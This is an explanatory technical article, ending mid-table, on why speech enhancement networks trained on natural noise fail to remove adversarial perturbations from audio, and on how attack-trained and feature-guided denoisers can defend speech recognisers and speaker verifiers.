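# Why speech enhancement models fail to remove adversarial perturbations from audio, and how denoisers can be built for them

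## Speech enhancement and adversarial perturbations

Speech enhancement cleans up recordings of speech by removing traffic, babble, fan hum and echo, and by repairing damage from poor microphones and bad connections. Neural networks now do most of this work, in hearing aids and calls and as a first stage for other speech software. An adversarial perturbation is also an unwanted signal on top of speech, but unlike environmental noise, it is designed around a model: an attacker computes it, sample by sample, to cause one particular machine-learning model to make a mistake. A listener may notice nothing, while a speech recogniser returns the wrong words or a speaker verifier mistakes one person for another.

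Enhancement networks that remove street noise very well often leave adversarial perturbations almost untouched, even though running audio through such a network before it reaches the recogniser seems like a ready-made defence. The way engineers train these networks and the way attackers compute perturbations may help explain why.

### Training an enhancement network

The recipe needs clean speech, a library of recorded noise and a program that mixes them. For each training example the program picks a clean clip $x$ and a noise clip $n$, chooses a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR, the ratio of speech power to noise power in decibels), scales the noise to fit and adds the two:

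$$\tilde{x} = x + k\,n, \qquad k = \sqrt{\frac{P_x}{P_n \cdot 10^{\mathrm{SNR}/10}}}$$

Here $P_x$ and $P_n$ are the average powers of the speech and noise clips. If both are equally loud and the program has selected 5 dB, $k$ is about 0.56. The network takes in the mixture and outputs an estimate of the clean clip. A loss function measures how far the estimate is from $x$, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce that distance. After training on hundreds of hours of pairs, the network estimates clean speech from noisy speech, even when the noise was not in the library.

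*URGENT Challenge* (Zhang, Scheibler and colleagues, 2024) launched a series of speech enhancement competitions. Its baseline networks are trained with a typical loss, which adds the absolute difference between the enhanced and clean waveforms to a multi-resolution STFT loss that compares their spectrograms. A spectrogram, the output of a short-time Fourier transform (STFT), records how much energy each short slice of sound has at each frequency. Short slices place a sound precisely in time and long ones separate neighbouring frequencies, so the loss compares spectrograms at four window lengths, from 256 to 1,024 samples. Two of the three baseline networks also work on spectrograms internally. The third, Conv-TasNet, is a time-domain model, which takes in and outputs waveforms.

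The SNRs in that first edition ran from -5 dB, where the noise is nearly twice the amplitude of the speech, to 20 dB, where it is a tenth. Two later systems, *UniPASE* (2026) and *LIFT-SE* (2026), used SNRs between -5 and 15 dB, and *UniPASE* mixed its data with the second edition's official scripts. The *Data* page of the third URGENT Challenge gives three sample mixtures, at about 16.1, 2.4 and 1.4 dB, and lists roughly 550 hours of noise from urban recordings, crowd-sourced clips and a music archive. *ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists seven distortions that an entry had to handle, none of which is an adversarial perturbation: additive noise, reverberation, clipping, bandwidth limitation, codec distortion, packet loss and wind noise.

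Noise in the clean half of the training pairs may also matter. *Less is More* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined the 2,500 hours of "clean" speech from the second edition and found faint wideband noise in some recordings, among other faults. A network trained on the best 700 hours beat one trained on everything on all the automatic quality scores that need no reference recording. Networks are trained to reproduce whatever is in the target, so faint noise in the targets plausibly makes them let faint noise through. The paper did not test this with adversarial perturbations.

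### The victims and their error rates

Adding a perturbation $\delta$ to speech $x$ gives the adversarial speech $x' = x + \delta$. The model under attack is called the victim model. The two common victims are speech recognisers, which turn a waveform into words, and speaker verifiers, which check whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. A verifier uses a speaker encoder to turn each recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and accepts the claim if the new embedding is close enough to the one on file.

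An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error, whereas a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong output. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, regard targeted attacks as the greater worry for speech recognisers because untargeted ones only garble the transcript. Against a speaker verifier, a targeted attack impersonates someone, and an untargeted one hides who is speaking. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that the same technique can protect a speaker's privacy, in which case the party removing the perturbation is the adversary.

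Word error rate (WER) is the number of words an automatic speech recognition (ASR) system substitutes, omits or inserts, divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. It can exceed 100% because insertions count. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a person says "This is the human ASR output", the attacker wants the system to return "Transfer $1000 from my account", and the system returns "Transfer is sand from my account". Compared with what the person said, five of six words are wrong, a WER of 83%. Compared with the attacker's phrase, there is one substitution and one insertion over five words, a WER of 40%. A defender wants a low WER against the person's words and a high WER against the attacker's phrase.

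Verifiers are usually evaluated by their equal error rate (EER). A stricter threshold rejects more impostors but also more of the right people, and the EER is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally frequent. For example, if a verifier wrongly rejects 4 of 100 recordings from the right people and accepts 4 of 100 from impostors, the EER is 4%. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, an attack raised the EER for male speakers from 1.21% to 56.74%, which is worse than guessing, because the perturbation had moved recordings further from their own speaker's embedding than many strangers' recordings were.

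That figure comes from a white-box test, where the attacker has the victim model's weights. In a black-box test, where Chen and colleagues played the same adversarial speech to a different speaker encoder, the EER was 18.01%. So a perturbation works less well, though still noticeably, on models it wasn't made for.

### How large the perturbation may be

Without a limit on the size of the perturbation $\delta$, an attacker could drown out the speech. Most attacks therefore impose $\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon$ for some norm. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value of any sample in $\delta$. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared samples, so it grows with total energy.

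In one second of audio with 16,000 samples, scaled from -1 to 1, a perturbation $\delta$ whose samples are all either +0.001 or -0.001 has an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.001 and an $L_2$ norm of about 0.126. A click that puts the same energy into one sample has the same $L_2$ norm, but its $L_\infty$ norm is also about 0.126. Unlike an $L_2$ limit, an $L_\infty$ limit therefore forces the attacker to spread the perturbation thinly over the recording.

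Neither norm takes account of how loud the speech is, which is why papers often report SNR as well. Decibels measure power on a logarithmic scale, and power goes with the square of amplitude, so the amplitude ratio is

$$10^{\mathrm{SNR}/20} = 10^{30/20} \approx 31.6$$

for a perturbation at 30 dB. Its amplitude is about 1 to 32 against the speech. This is a realistic level: the attacks in Chen and colleagues' experiments sat between about 31 and 33 dB. The quietest noise in a training set that runs from -5 to 15 dB has an amplitude of 1 to 5.6, so a 30 dB perturbation is more than five times fainter than anything the mixing program added.

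### Computing the perturbation

Training a network uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The common attacks hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the audio instead, which measures how the loss would change if each audio sample changed slightly.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once. With $f$ for the victim model, $y$ for the correct output and $L$ for the loss,

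$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

The attack moves every sample up or down by the full allowance $\epsilon$, using the gradient to choose the direction that raises the loss. No single change is audible, but there are 16,000 of them per second, and their effects on the loss add up. However, the gradient describes the loss only near $x$, so a full step may overshoot.

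Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

1. Start with $\delta_0 = 0$, or with a little random noise.
2. Feed $x + \delta_i$ to the victim and compute the gradient of the loss for every sample.
3. Move each sample of $\delta_i$ by a step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip any sample that has left the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, and go back to step 2.

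In one line,

$$\delta_{i+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta_i), y))\big)$$

For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired output and changes the plus sign to a minus to reduce the loss on that output. Under an $L_2$ limit, step 4 scales down the whole perturbation instead of clipping individual samples. FGSM is PGD with one step and $\alpha = \epsilon$.

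The extra steps make the attack much stronger. Joshi and colleagues ran targeted attacks on an undefended recogniser, using 100 utterances from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.01. FGSM raised the WER from 4.53% on clean speech to 11.56%, PGD with 7 steps raised it to 63.63%, and PGD with 500 steps raised it to 97.81%. Getting the recogniser to output the attacker's own phrase was harder. With 7 steps, the WER against the target phrase never fell below 90%, and even with 500 steps it was 40.71% at this limit. A result against PGD is therefore hard to interpret without the number of steps and the size limit.

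MI-FGSM, the momentum version, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along the sign of that total:

$$g_{i+1} = \eta\, g_i + \frac{\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta_i), y)}{\|\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta_i), y)\|_1}, \qquad \delta_{i+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{i+1})\big)$$

Dividing by the $L_1$ norm (the sum of absolute values) gives every step's gradient the same weight, and $\eta$ sets how fast old gradients fade. Suppose the gradient for one sample is 6 at the first step and -2 at the second. Plain iteration moves the sample up and then back to where it began. With $\eta = 1$, the running total is 6 and then 4, so the sample moves up twice. Momentum smooths out such reversals, which may reflect quirks of the victim model at one point more than a lasting weakness. Chen and colleagues used MI-FGSM against their speaker encoder, with a loss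 that grows with the angle between the embeddings of the adversarial and original speech.

Carlini-Wagner attacks minimise the size of the perturbation instead of capping it at a fixed budget. The objective also includes a penalty that becomes zero once the attacked model gives a wrong output, so these attacks tend to find very small perturbations.

### A denoiser in front of the victim

The defence puts a denoiser $D$ between the incoming audio and the victim, so that the victim computes $f(D(x'))$ instead of $f(x')$. This kind of processing is called purification. $D$ may be a noise-trained denoiser, trained as described above, or an attack-trained denoiser, which is trained on adversarial speech instead of noisy mixtures, with the clean originals still as targets.

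The main appeal of an attack-trained denoiser is that the victim model doesn't need retraining. The alternative is adversarial training, in which the victim trains on freshly computed attacks. Joshi and colleagues report that full adversarial training leads to convergence problems in speech recognition, and that even fine-tuning a trained recogniser on attacks may reduce accuracy on clean speech. *AdvEst* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to identify which attack produced a given recording, adds that a retrained victim may remain vulnerable to attack algorithms that were missing from its training. An attack-trained denoiser could well share this weakness, but it is a smaller network and can be placed in front of a recogniser whose weights the defender cannot change. Its drawbacks are that all clean speech must pass through it too, and that an attacker who has its weights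 can compute an adaptive attack through the denoiser and victim together.

What counts as success depends on what the denoiser is for. One aim is to restore the original waveform, which an investigator would want, or anyone who means to listen to the recording. The usual measure is the scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio (SI-SNR), which ignores overall volume. It first finds the multiple $a$ of the clean signal $x$ that best fits the processed signal $\hat{x}$ and then treats whatever is left over as noise:

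$$\text{SI-SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\|a x\|^2}{\|\hat{x} - a x\|^2}, \qquad a = \frac{\langle \hat{x}, x\rangle}{\|x\|^2}$$

Suppose the clean signal has two samples, (10, 0), and the processed signal is (5, 0.5). The scaled copy of the clean signal that best fits the processed one is (5, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0.5). The scaled copy has an energy of 25 and the error has an energy of 0.25, a ratio of 100, so the SI-SNR is 20 dB. Ordinary SNR includes the drop in volume in the error, so it is about 6 dB. Chen and colleagues treat the original as restored only when SI-SNR exceeds 50 dB and the mean squared error is close to zero.

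The other aim is to restore the victim's correct output, which WER and EER measure. A defence can improve these scores while moving the waveform further from the original. Chen and colleagues tried quantisation, which rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of a fixed number, on speech that MI-FGSM had perturbed. SI-SNR fell from 31.23 to 26.73 dB, yet the EER for male speakers dropped from 56.74% to 18.51%. Rounding left the perturbation in the audio but disrupted its pattern, which only worked when thousands of small changes lined up. Conversely, a denoiser that halves a perturbation's amplitude gains 6 dB of SI-SNR, but the remaining half may still fool the victim.

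Joshi and colleagues found it difficult to choose a denoiser that could estimate adversarial perturbations for AdvEst because most enhancement models and loss functions are designed for natural environmental noise. If they are right, the next questions are whether enhancement models fail on these perturbations because of the noise in the training pairs, the loss or the architecture, and how much protection a denoiser gains when that part is changed.

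## The theory of why denoisers trained on natural noise miss attacks

*AdvEst*, by Joshi and colleagues, also calls environmental noise "very different" from adversarial perturbations. A perturbation differs from traffic noise in its loudness, sound, origin and effect on the victim model, and each difference would need a different fix. Some of these explanations for why denoisers miss attacks can be tested with simple mathematics, while others are still conjecture.

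### The best denoiser under squared loss

Suppose a denoiser $D$ receives $y = x + n$, clean speech plus noise, and training minimises its average squared error. For any $D$, that error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|D(y)-x\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|D(y)-\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]-x\|^2$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]$ is the conditional mean, the average of all the clean signals that could have produced the input $y$, weighted by how likely each one is. The second part is the same for every denoiser, and the first part is zero when $D(y) = \mathbb{E}[x\mid y]$, so the conditional mean is the best output. For example, if a noisy input comes from a clean value of 0.2 half the time and 0.4 the other half, the best output is 0.3. Under absolute error, which many enhancement networks use, the best output for each sample is the median instead.

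This average is taken over the speech and noise in the training set. It does not depend on the victim model or on any kind of signal that the mixing program never adds. However, the result strictly applies only to inputs that resemble the training mixtures. On other inputs, a real network's output depends on how it generalises.

To put numbers on this, take one frequency bin of a spectrogram (one frequency in one short slice of sound) and treat the speech and noise in it as independent Gaussian variables with zero mean and average powers $S$ and $N$. The conditional mean is then the input times a fixed factor, called the Wiener gain:

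$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Y] = \frac{S}{S+N}\,Y$$

| Speech relative to noise in the bin | Wiener gain | Reduction of everything in the bin |
|---|---|---|
| 30 dB | 0.999 | 0.009 dB |
| 15 dB | 0.969 | 0.27 dB |
| 0 dB | 0.5 | 6 dB |
| -20 dB | 0.0099 | 40 dB |

A perturbation 30 dB below the speech in its bin therefore loses about 0.009 dB. The speech loses the same amount, so the ratio between them doesn't change. If the denoiser overestimates the noise and applies the gain for a speech-to-noise ratio of 15 dB, which matches the quietest noise in some training sets, the perturbation still loses only 0.27 dB. In a pause, where the perturbation may be 20 dB stronger than everything else in the bin, the same formula reduces it by 40 dB.

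So a denoiser of this kind can remove a perturbation from silence but not where it overlaps speech. The assumptions behind this conclusion are crude. Bins of real speech are not independent. Voiced sounds, for instance, have their energy at multiples of the pitch, and a network that has learned such patterns may be able to infer what a bin should contain. Some networks also multiply each bin by a complex number, which can change its phase as well as its magnitude. With speech $X$ and a perturbation $\Delta$ in the bin, the factor $X/(X+\Delta)$ would restore the speech exactly, but computing it requires an estimate of $\Delta$.

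Faintness alone can't explain why denoisers trained on natural noise miss attacks. Chen and colleagues trained a denoiser on noise at 28 to 36 dB, about the level of their attack, and it raised the SI-SNR only from 31.23 to 31.29 dB. The same architecture trained on attacks reached 35.10 dB.

The noise-trained network may even have removed less of the perturbation than the Wiener gain allows. If a perturbation has the same power throughout a recording and a fifth of the recording is silence, clearing the silent part alone would cut its total power by about 1 dB. One possible reason is background noise in the clean targets, which came from LibriSpeech. *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (Zesheng Chen, 2022) notes that this noise is audible in some LibriSpeech recordings. A network that has to reproduce one faint noise and remove another may well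 leave both, but this is a guess.

### What perturbations look like

How much of a perturbation a Wiener-like denoiser could remove depends on how much of it lies in silence. Zesheng Chen examined this for FAKEBOB, a black-box attack on speaker verifiers that estimates gradients from the verifier's scores. With an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.002, the perturbation in one example was spread evenly over time and frequency, much like white noise. During speech, the waveform ranged from -0.27 to 0.22, so the perturbation made almost no visible difference. In a 32-millisecond pause, the original signal stayed within 0.0008 and the perturbation dominated, raising the energy above 7 kHz from $7.7 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5.6 \times 10^{-3}$, a factor of more than 700.

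This pattern was regular enough to build a detector on. The detector finds the moment in a recording with the least energy above 7 kHz and flags the recording if that energy exceeds a threshold. It missed only one of 1,872 recordings attacked with FAKEBOB to fool one type of verifier, and that recording had failed to fool the verifier anyway. Zesheng Chen points out that an attacker who knows about the detector can leave the quietest moments unperturbed.

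The accompanying theory assumes that the perturbation is independent Gaussian noise, though a perturbation can have roughly the spectrum of white noise without being random. The formula predicted the high-frequency energy well when Zesheng Chen added real white noise to recordings, but this doesn't show that perturbations are Gaussian. In fact, when perturbations were limited to ±0.002, their standard deviation in the quietest moment averaged 0.00155. Samples spread uniformly between those limits would have a standard deviation of 0.00115, so many of them must have been close to a limit, as one would expect from an attack that moves in steps of a fixed size.

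Chang, Chen and colleagues make the same distinction in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems*. FAKEBOB perturbations resemble white noise in the waveform and the spectrogram, but they are designed to fool the verifier. *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (2017), which attacked models that infer things like emotion from a voice, found perturbations that covered a broad spectrum and sounded like ordinary noise. It predicted that simple filtering would have difficulty removing them.

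Nielsen and Tan (2022), in *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition*, studied Carlini-Wagner attacks on the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. The perturbation stood out most at high frequencies because speech has little energy there. They trained detectors on half-second blocks of audio and scored them by the chance that an attacked block gets a higher rating than a clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. With features that resolve high frequencies finely, the score was 0.993 for pauses and 0.944 for speech. With standard features, which resolve low frequencies finely, it was 0.970 and 0.833. So the perturbation was present in both pauses and speech, but speech partly hid it. In an example with babble noise at 10 dB, it was even harder to see.

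Not every attack spreads its energy like this, because attackers can at least partly choose which frequencies to use. *HASP* (2018) describes an optimised perturbation with extra energy around the loudest components of the speech. Xu (2026), in *Silence-the-Mimic*, shapes perturbations to stop voice-cloning systems from copying a speaker. The method puts most of the change in parts of the spectrogram that louder sounds will mask for a listener, and allows only small changes elsewhere. Filters that cut low and high frequencies by 30 dB only reduced the share of cloned clips that a verifier rejected from 98.8% to 91.6%. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) showed that attacks on images can work using low frequencies alone, and suggested, without testing it, that the same was likely for speech.

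An unnatural shape is a doubtful explanation for why denoisers fail, because a perturbation that resembles white noise may well be similar to sounds they met in training. For example, Sreeram, Mehlman and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a denoiser on speech with white noise and pink noise (which is stronger at low frequencies) at 18 to 30 dB in *Perceptual-Based Deep-Learning Denoiser as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems*.

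To support "very different", Joshi and colleagues cite only *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021), a paper about image classifiers. Shamir and colleagues argue that natural images lie on or near a thin surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible images, and that this surface may have 10 to 100 times fewer dimensions than the space. In their account, training pulls a classifier's decision boundary very close to the surface, so the shortest way across the boundary is almost perpendicular to the surface. Such a step has little to do with what the target class looks like, and they say that most perturbations resemble "a featureless small-magnitude random noise".

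If the same geometry held for speech, it should help a denoiser. Suppose clean signals fill a flat $k$-dimensional surface in a space of $n$ dimensions. Projecting an input onto the surface removes a perpendicular perturbation completely, but leaves a fraction $k/n$ of the energy of white noise. A denoiser that worked this way would therefore do better on attacks than on noise. Since noise-trained denoisers can do very badly on attacks, either audio perturbations are not perpendicular to the surface or the networks learn something much cruder than projection. Shamir and colleagues' experiments were on images and synthetic data, so they can't show which is true for speech.

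### Small in energy, large in effect

A spectrogram's magnitudes give the energy of a perturbation in each bin, but they don't reveal whether thousands of small changes push the victim model in the same direction. To see how much this matters, imagine a victim that computes a linear score from one second of audio:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{16000} w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \pm 1$$

Suppose the attacker may change each of the 16,000 samples by 0.001. If the sign of every change matches the sign of its weight, the changes add up and the score moves by $16{,}000 \times 0.001 = 16$. If the signs are random, most changes cancel and the score typically moves by $\sqrt{16{,}000} \times 0.001 \approx 0.126$. The two signals have the same energy, but the aligned one moves the score about 126 times as far. A denoiser would have to reduce the aligned signal by $20\log_{10} 126 \approx 42$ dB to make it as harmless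 as the random one.

An attack may not need to move the victim's score that far to change its decision. If a movement of 1 is enough, the defender needs to reduce the perturbation by about 24 dB. A denoiser that removes 20 dB, which would be excellent for speech enhancement, still leaves a movement of 1.6, so the attack succeeds.

The example also shows a way to defend the victim without removing the perturbation. Flipping the sign of each change at random would eliminate nearly all of the perturbation's effect without reducing its energy. Quantisation may have helped Chen and colleagues' speaker verifier in roughly this way.

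Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, credit Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with the idea that small effects accumulate over many weights. The idea is only an illustration here, because real recognisers are not linear. If the loss were linear in the audio, a single full-size FGSM step would be the strongest possible attack under an $L_\infty$ limit. But in the attacks on a LibriSpeech recogniser described earlier, seven smaller steps did far more damage than one. The 42 dB figure is therefore not a target for real denoisers, though the gap between energy and effect very probably exists in real recognisers too.

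### Dependence on the speech and the victim

The mixing program chooses each noise clip without regard to the speech, which it uses only to set the noise level. A gradient attack computes the perturbation $\delta = g(x, f)$ from both the speech $x$ and the victim model $f$. The same speech therefore gets a different perturbation when the victim model changes, though the loudness and spectrum may stay the same. A denoiser trained on natural noise gets no training signal for learning $g$.

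This dependence can help the defender. Suppose an attack raises every positive sample by 0.001 and lowers every negative sample by 0.001. The perturbation has too little energy for a Wiener filter to remove it from under speech, but anyone who knows the rule can undo it exactly by moving each sample 0.001 back towards zero. More generally, if no two clean recordings lead to the same adversarial recording, the conditional mean under the attack is the original speech, so perfect removal is possible in principle. Training on attacks could therefore help far more than the perturbation's energy would suggest. However, a network may not be able to learn a real attack's rule from examples, because that rule involves repeatedly computing gradients through the whole victim model.

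Some attacks delete parts of the speech, which leaves a denoiser with no added sound to remove. The Kenansville attack, which Sreeram and colleagues tried to defend against, breaks speech into its frequency components and deletes all those below a certain strength. The perturbation therefore depends on the speech, since it is the deleted components with their sign reversed. A Wiener gain can't restore them, because any gain times zero is zero. A network would have to reconstruct them from the rest of the speech.

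Perturbations depend only partly on the victim model, as Chen and colleagues' black-box transfer tests already suggested. Xu computed perturbations on three open voice-cloning models and tried them on ElevenLabs, a commercial system whose weights are not public. A verifier rejected 71.5% of the resulting clones. The perturbations evidently exploit something that different models have in common, so a denoiser trained on attacks against one model might also protect another.

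### What the training losses measure

Squared error makes the mathematics easy, but many enhancement networks, including the URGENT baselines, train on an absolute waveform difference plus a multi-resolution STFT loss. Sreeram and colleagues give formulas for both. With $x$ for the clean waveform and $\hat{x}$ for the denoised one, the first is the $L_1$ loss:

$$L_1(x,\hat{x}) = \|x-\hat{x}\|_1 = \sum_t |x_t - \hat{x}_t|$$

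The multi-resolution STFT loss compares the magnitudes of their spectrograms in two ways and sums the results over several settings:

$$L_{sc} = \frac{\big\|\,|\mathrm{STFT}(x)| - |\mathrm{STFT}(\hat{x})|\,\big\|_F}{\big\|\,|\mathrm{STFT}(x)|\,\big\|_F}, \qquad L_{mag} = \frac{1}{T}\big\|\log|\mathrm{STFT}(x)| - \log|\mathrm{STFT}(\hat{x})|\big\|_1$$

$$L_{\mathrm{STFT}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(L_{sc}^{(i)} + L_{mag}^{(i)}\big)$$

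The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, $T$ adjusts for length, and $M$ is the number of settings. Sreeram and colleagues used three settings, with windows of 240, 600 and 1,200 samples.

The $L_1$ loss penalises a sample error of 0.001 equally whether or not it pushes the victim towards a mistake. In the linear example, the aligned and random perturbations have identical $L_1$ losses. Faint signals also add little to the loss. Leaving in a perturbation at 30 dB SNR adds about 18 times less than leaving in noise of the same kind at 5 dB, and 316 times less under squared error. Small imperfections in the denoised speech can easily add more to the loss than the perturbation does.

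The STFT loss ignores phase. A waveform and its upside-down copy have the same spectrogram magnitudes, so the loss between them is zero. A perturbation 30 dB below the speech in a bin changes the magnitude by about 3% if it is in phase with the speech, but by only 0.05% if it has the same energy and is a quarter of a cycle out of phase.

The spectral convergence term $L_{sc}$ divides the error by the size of the speech spectrogram, so a perturbation 30 dB below the speech can contribute at most about 0.03. The logarithmic term $L_{mag}$ gives quiet bins more weight. A perturbation changes the logarithm by at most about 0.03 in a bin where speech is 30 dB stronger, but by more than 2 in a silent bin where the perturbation is ten times as strong as the recording. This loss therefore encourages the model to behave like the Wiener gain, cleaning up the pauses and leaving the speech alone.

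Sreeram and colleagues added a third loss term, based on a network that predicts whether people would hear a difference between two recordings. This seems an odd defence, because attackers often design perturbations that people won't notice, and an accurate model of hearing should assign those almost no loss. Fine-tuning with this term improved recognition somewhat at most attack strengths, but it also used new noisy data, so the term may not have caused the improvement.

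None of these losses contains the victim $f$. A denoiser that brought them to zero would still output the clean speech, but when some error is unavoidable, the losses don't distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones.

### Error amplification and feature-guided training

Liao and colleagues demonstrated this problem with images. They built 210,000 adversarial images, mostly with FGSM and its iterated version, and trained a denoiser to minimise the $L_1$ distance to the clean pixels. They tested it on attacks against the image classifier Inception v3 that changed each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The denoiser cut the average distance from the clean images from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% without a defence to 13.8% with it. A simpler denoiser left a much larger distance of 0.0360, yet the classifier's accuracy with it was 36.7%.

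The better denoiser also altered clean images, by an average of 0.0150, but the classifier still classified 75.3% of them correctly. These errors barely affected accuracy, even though errors of almost the same total size greatly reduced it in the other case.

To find out where the damage came from, Liao and colleagues compared the classifier's internal activations for clean and altered images. With $f_l(x)$ for the activations at layer $l$ and $x_p$ for the altered image, they measured

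$$E_l(x_p,x) = \frac{\|f_l(x_p)-f_l(x)\|_1}{\|f_l(x)\|_1}$$

on 30 images. After denoising, the difference was small at the pixels but grew from layer to layer. At the top it was far larger than the difference caused by Gaussian noise and close to that of an attack with no denoising at all. They call this the error amplification effect. It resembles the linear example, in that the remaining error is small but still points in a direction to which the network is very sensitive.

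Their remedy was to compute the loss inside the victim:

$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

The victim classifier's weights stay fixed, and gradients pass through the classifier to train the denoiser. Training needs no labels, because the clean image provides the target activations. With $l$ set to the classifier's scores before they become probabilities, accuracy under the same attacks rose from 13.8% to 69.2%. Accuracy on clean images was 76.2%, half a percentage point below the undefended classifier. The denoised images had more pixel noise than the adversarial ones, because the denoiser removed some of the attack but added a perturbation of its own that helped restore the classifier's output.

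When Liao and colleagues placed the denoiser in front of ResNet, a classifier it had not been trained with, accuracy under attack was 71.7%, nearly matching the 72.9% for a denoiser trained on ResNet itself. But all these attacks were computed without taking the denoiser into account. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier together and reduced accuracy to 0%, with perturbations limited to only 4 on the same pixel scale.

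For speech, $f_l$ could be a speaker embedding or a hidden layer of a recogniser, and the denoiser could train without transcripts. The mathematics is the same, but the size of the benefit may differ. Liao and colleagues' comparison also tests only the choice of loss, because both their pixel-loss and feature-loss denoisers trained on attacks. The failure of the pixel-loss version shows that attack data doesn't guarantee a useful denoiser. The comparison doesn't measure how much a denoiser gains when attacks replace noise in the training pairs and everything else stays the same.

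## The same denoiser trained on noise and on attacks

Chen and colleagues trained one speech enhancement architecture twice, once on speech with environmental noise and once on adversarial speech, then tested both versions on the same attacks against a speaker verifier. More broadly, they wanted to find out how much of a perturbation a defender can remove at three levels of knowledge. An "ignorant" defender has never seen the attack, and either trains a denoiser on ordinary noise or uses a generic method such as rounding. A "semi-informed" defender can run the attack and train on pairs of clean and adversarial speech. In the "well-informed" case, the attack is a neural network trained together with the network that removes its perturbations.

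### The denoisers

*FRCRN* (2022) introduced the architecture that Chen and colleagues trained on noise and on attacks. FRCRN converts the waveform into a spectrogram that keeps phase as well as energy. An encoder condenses the spectrogram, and a decoder expands it into a mask with one complex number for each bin. Multiplying the noisy spectrogram by the mask and converting the result back gives the enhanced waveform. The convolutional layers only combine neighbouring frequencies, so FRCRN follows each one with a recurrent layer that carries information from the lowest frequency to the highest. This may help it relate the harmonics of a voice, which can be far apart. After training on mixtures with signal-to-noise ratios between 0 and 15 dB, FRCRN raised the SI-SNR from 9.07 to 19.78 dB on a standard test set with ordinary noise.

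Hu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DCCRN*, had already combined complex masks with an encoder, a decoder and recurrent layers that carry information forward in time. A version of their network won the real-time track of a 2020 noise suppression challenge. They trained it on mixtures between -5 and 20 dB, with SI-SNR as the loss. Chen and colleagues trained DCCRN only on attacks, so only FRCRN allows a direct comparison between training on noise and training on attacks.

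### The victim and the attacks

The attacked model was ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used speaker encoder that produces 192-dimensional embeddings. A second encoder was used for the black-box tests. The denoisers were trained on 960 hours of LibriSpeech from 2,338 speakers, and the tests used speech from 20 men and 20 women in a separate part of LibriSpeech.

The paper describes one matching and thirty non-matching trials per speaker. Taken literally, this means only 20 matching trials for each sex, so a single wrong rejection would raise the false rejection rate by 5 percentage points. Reported EERs such as 1.36% and 1.37% suggest there were many more trials, perhaps one set for each recording.

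The two iterative attacks were MI-FGSM, the momentum method, and the gradient relevance attack (GRA), a variant meant to transfer better to other models. Chen and colleagues don't give the size limit or number of steps for MI-FGSM, so its strength can be judged only from its results. GRA was slightly quieter and raised the EER for male speakers to 32.09%, compared with 56.74% for MI-FGSM.

The remaining attack, SSED, comes from *Symmetric Saliency-based Adversarial Attack To Speaker Identification* (2022), which found earlier attacks either expensive to compute or not very effective. SSED is a feedforward network: once trained, it perturbs any recording in a single pass, without computing gradients. An encoder condenses the waveform, and two decoders turn the result into a noise signal $n$, with values between -1 and 1, and a mask $m$, with values between 0 and 1. The mask marks the samples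 that matter most to the victim's decision. The perturbation is

$$\delta = \epsilon\,(n \odot m)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two signals sample by sample. Chen and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.05, so a sample with $n = 0.6$ and $m = 0.1$ changes by 0.003. In training, the generator learns to make the victim's embeddings of the clean and adversarial speech less similar, with small penalties for a large perturbation or mask.

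### What happened when attacks replaced noise

The table gives white-box EERs for male speakers. The WERs come from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which none of the attacks targeted.

| Attack | Denoiser | SI-SNR (dB) | EER (%) | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 1.21 | 4.08 |
| MI-FGSM | None | 31.23 | 56.74 | 4.82 |
| MI-FGSM | FRCRN trained on noise | 31.29 | 56.63 | 4.87 |
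| MI-FGSM | FRCRN trained on attacks | 35.10 | 30.67 | 4.45 |
| MI-FGSM | DCCRN trained on attacks | 31.45 | 32.42 | 4.52 |
| GRA | None | 33.25 | 32.09 | 4.21 |
| GRA | FRCRN trained on attacks | 36.44 | 13.58 | 4.40 |
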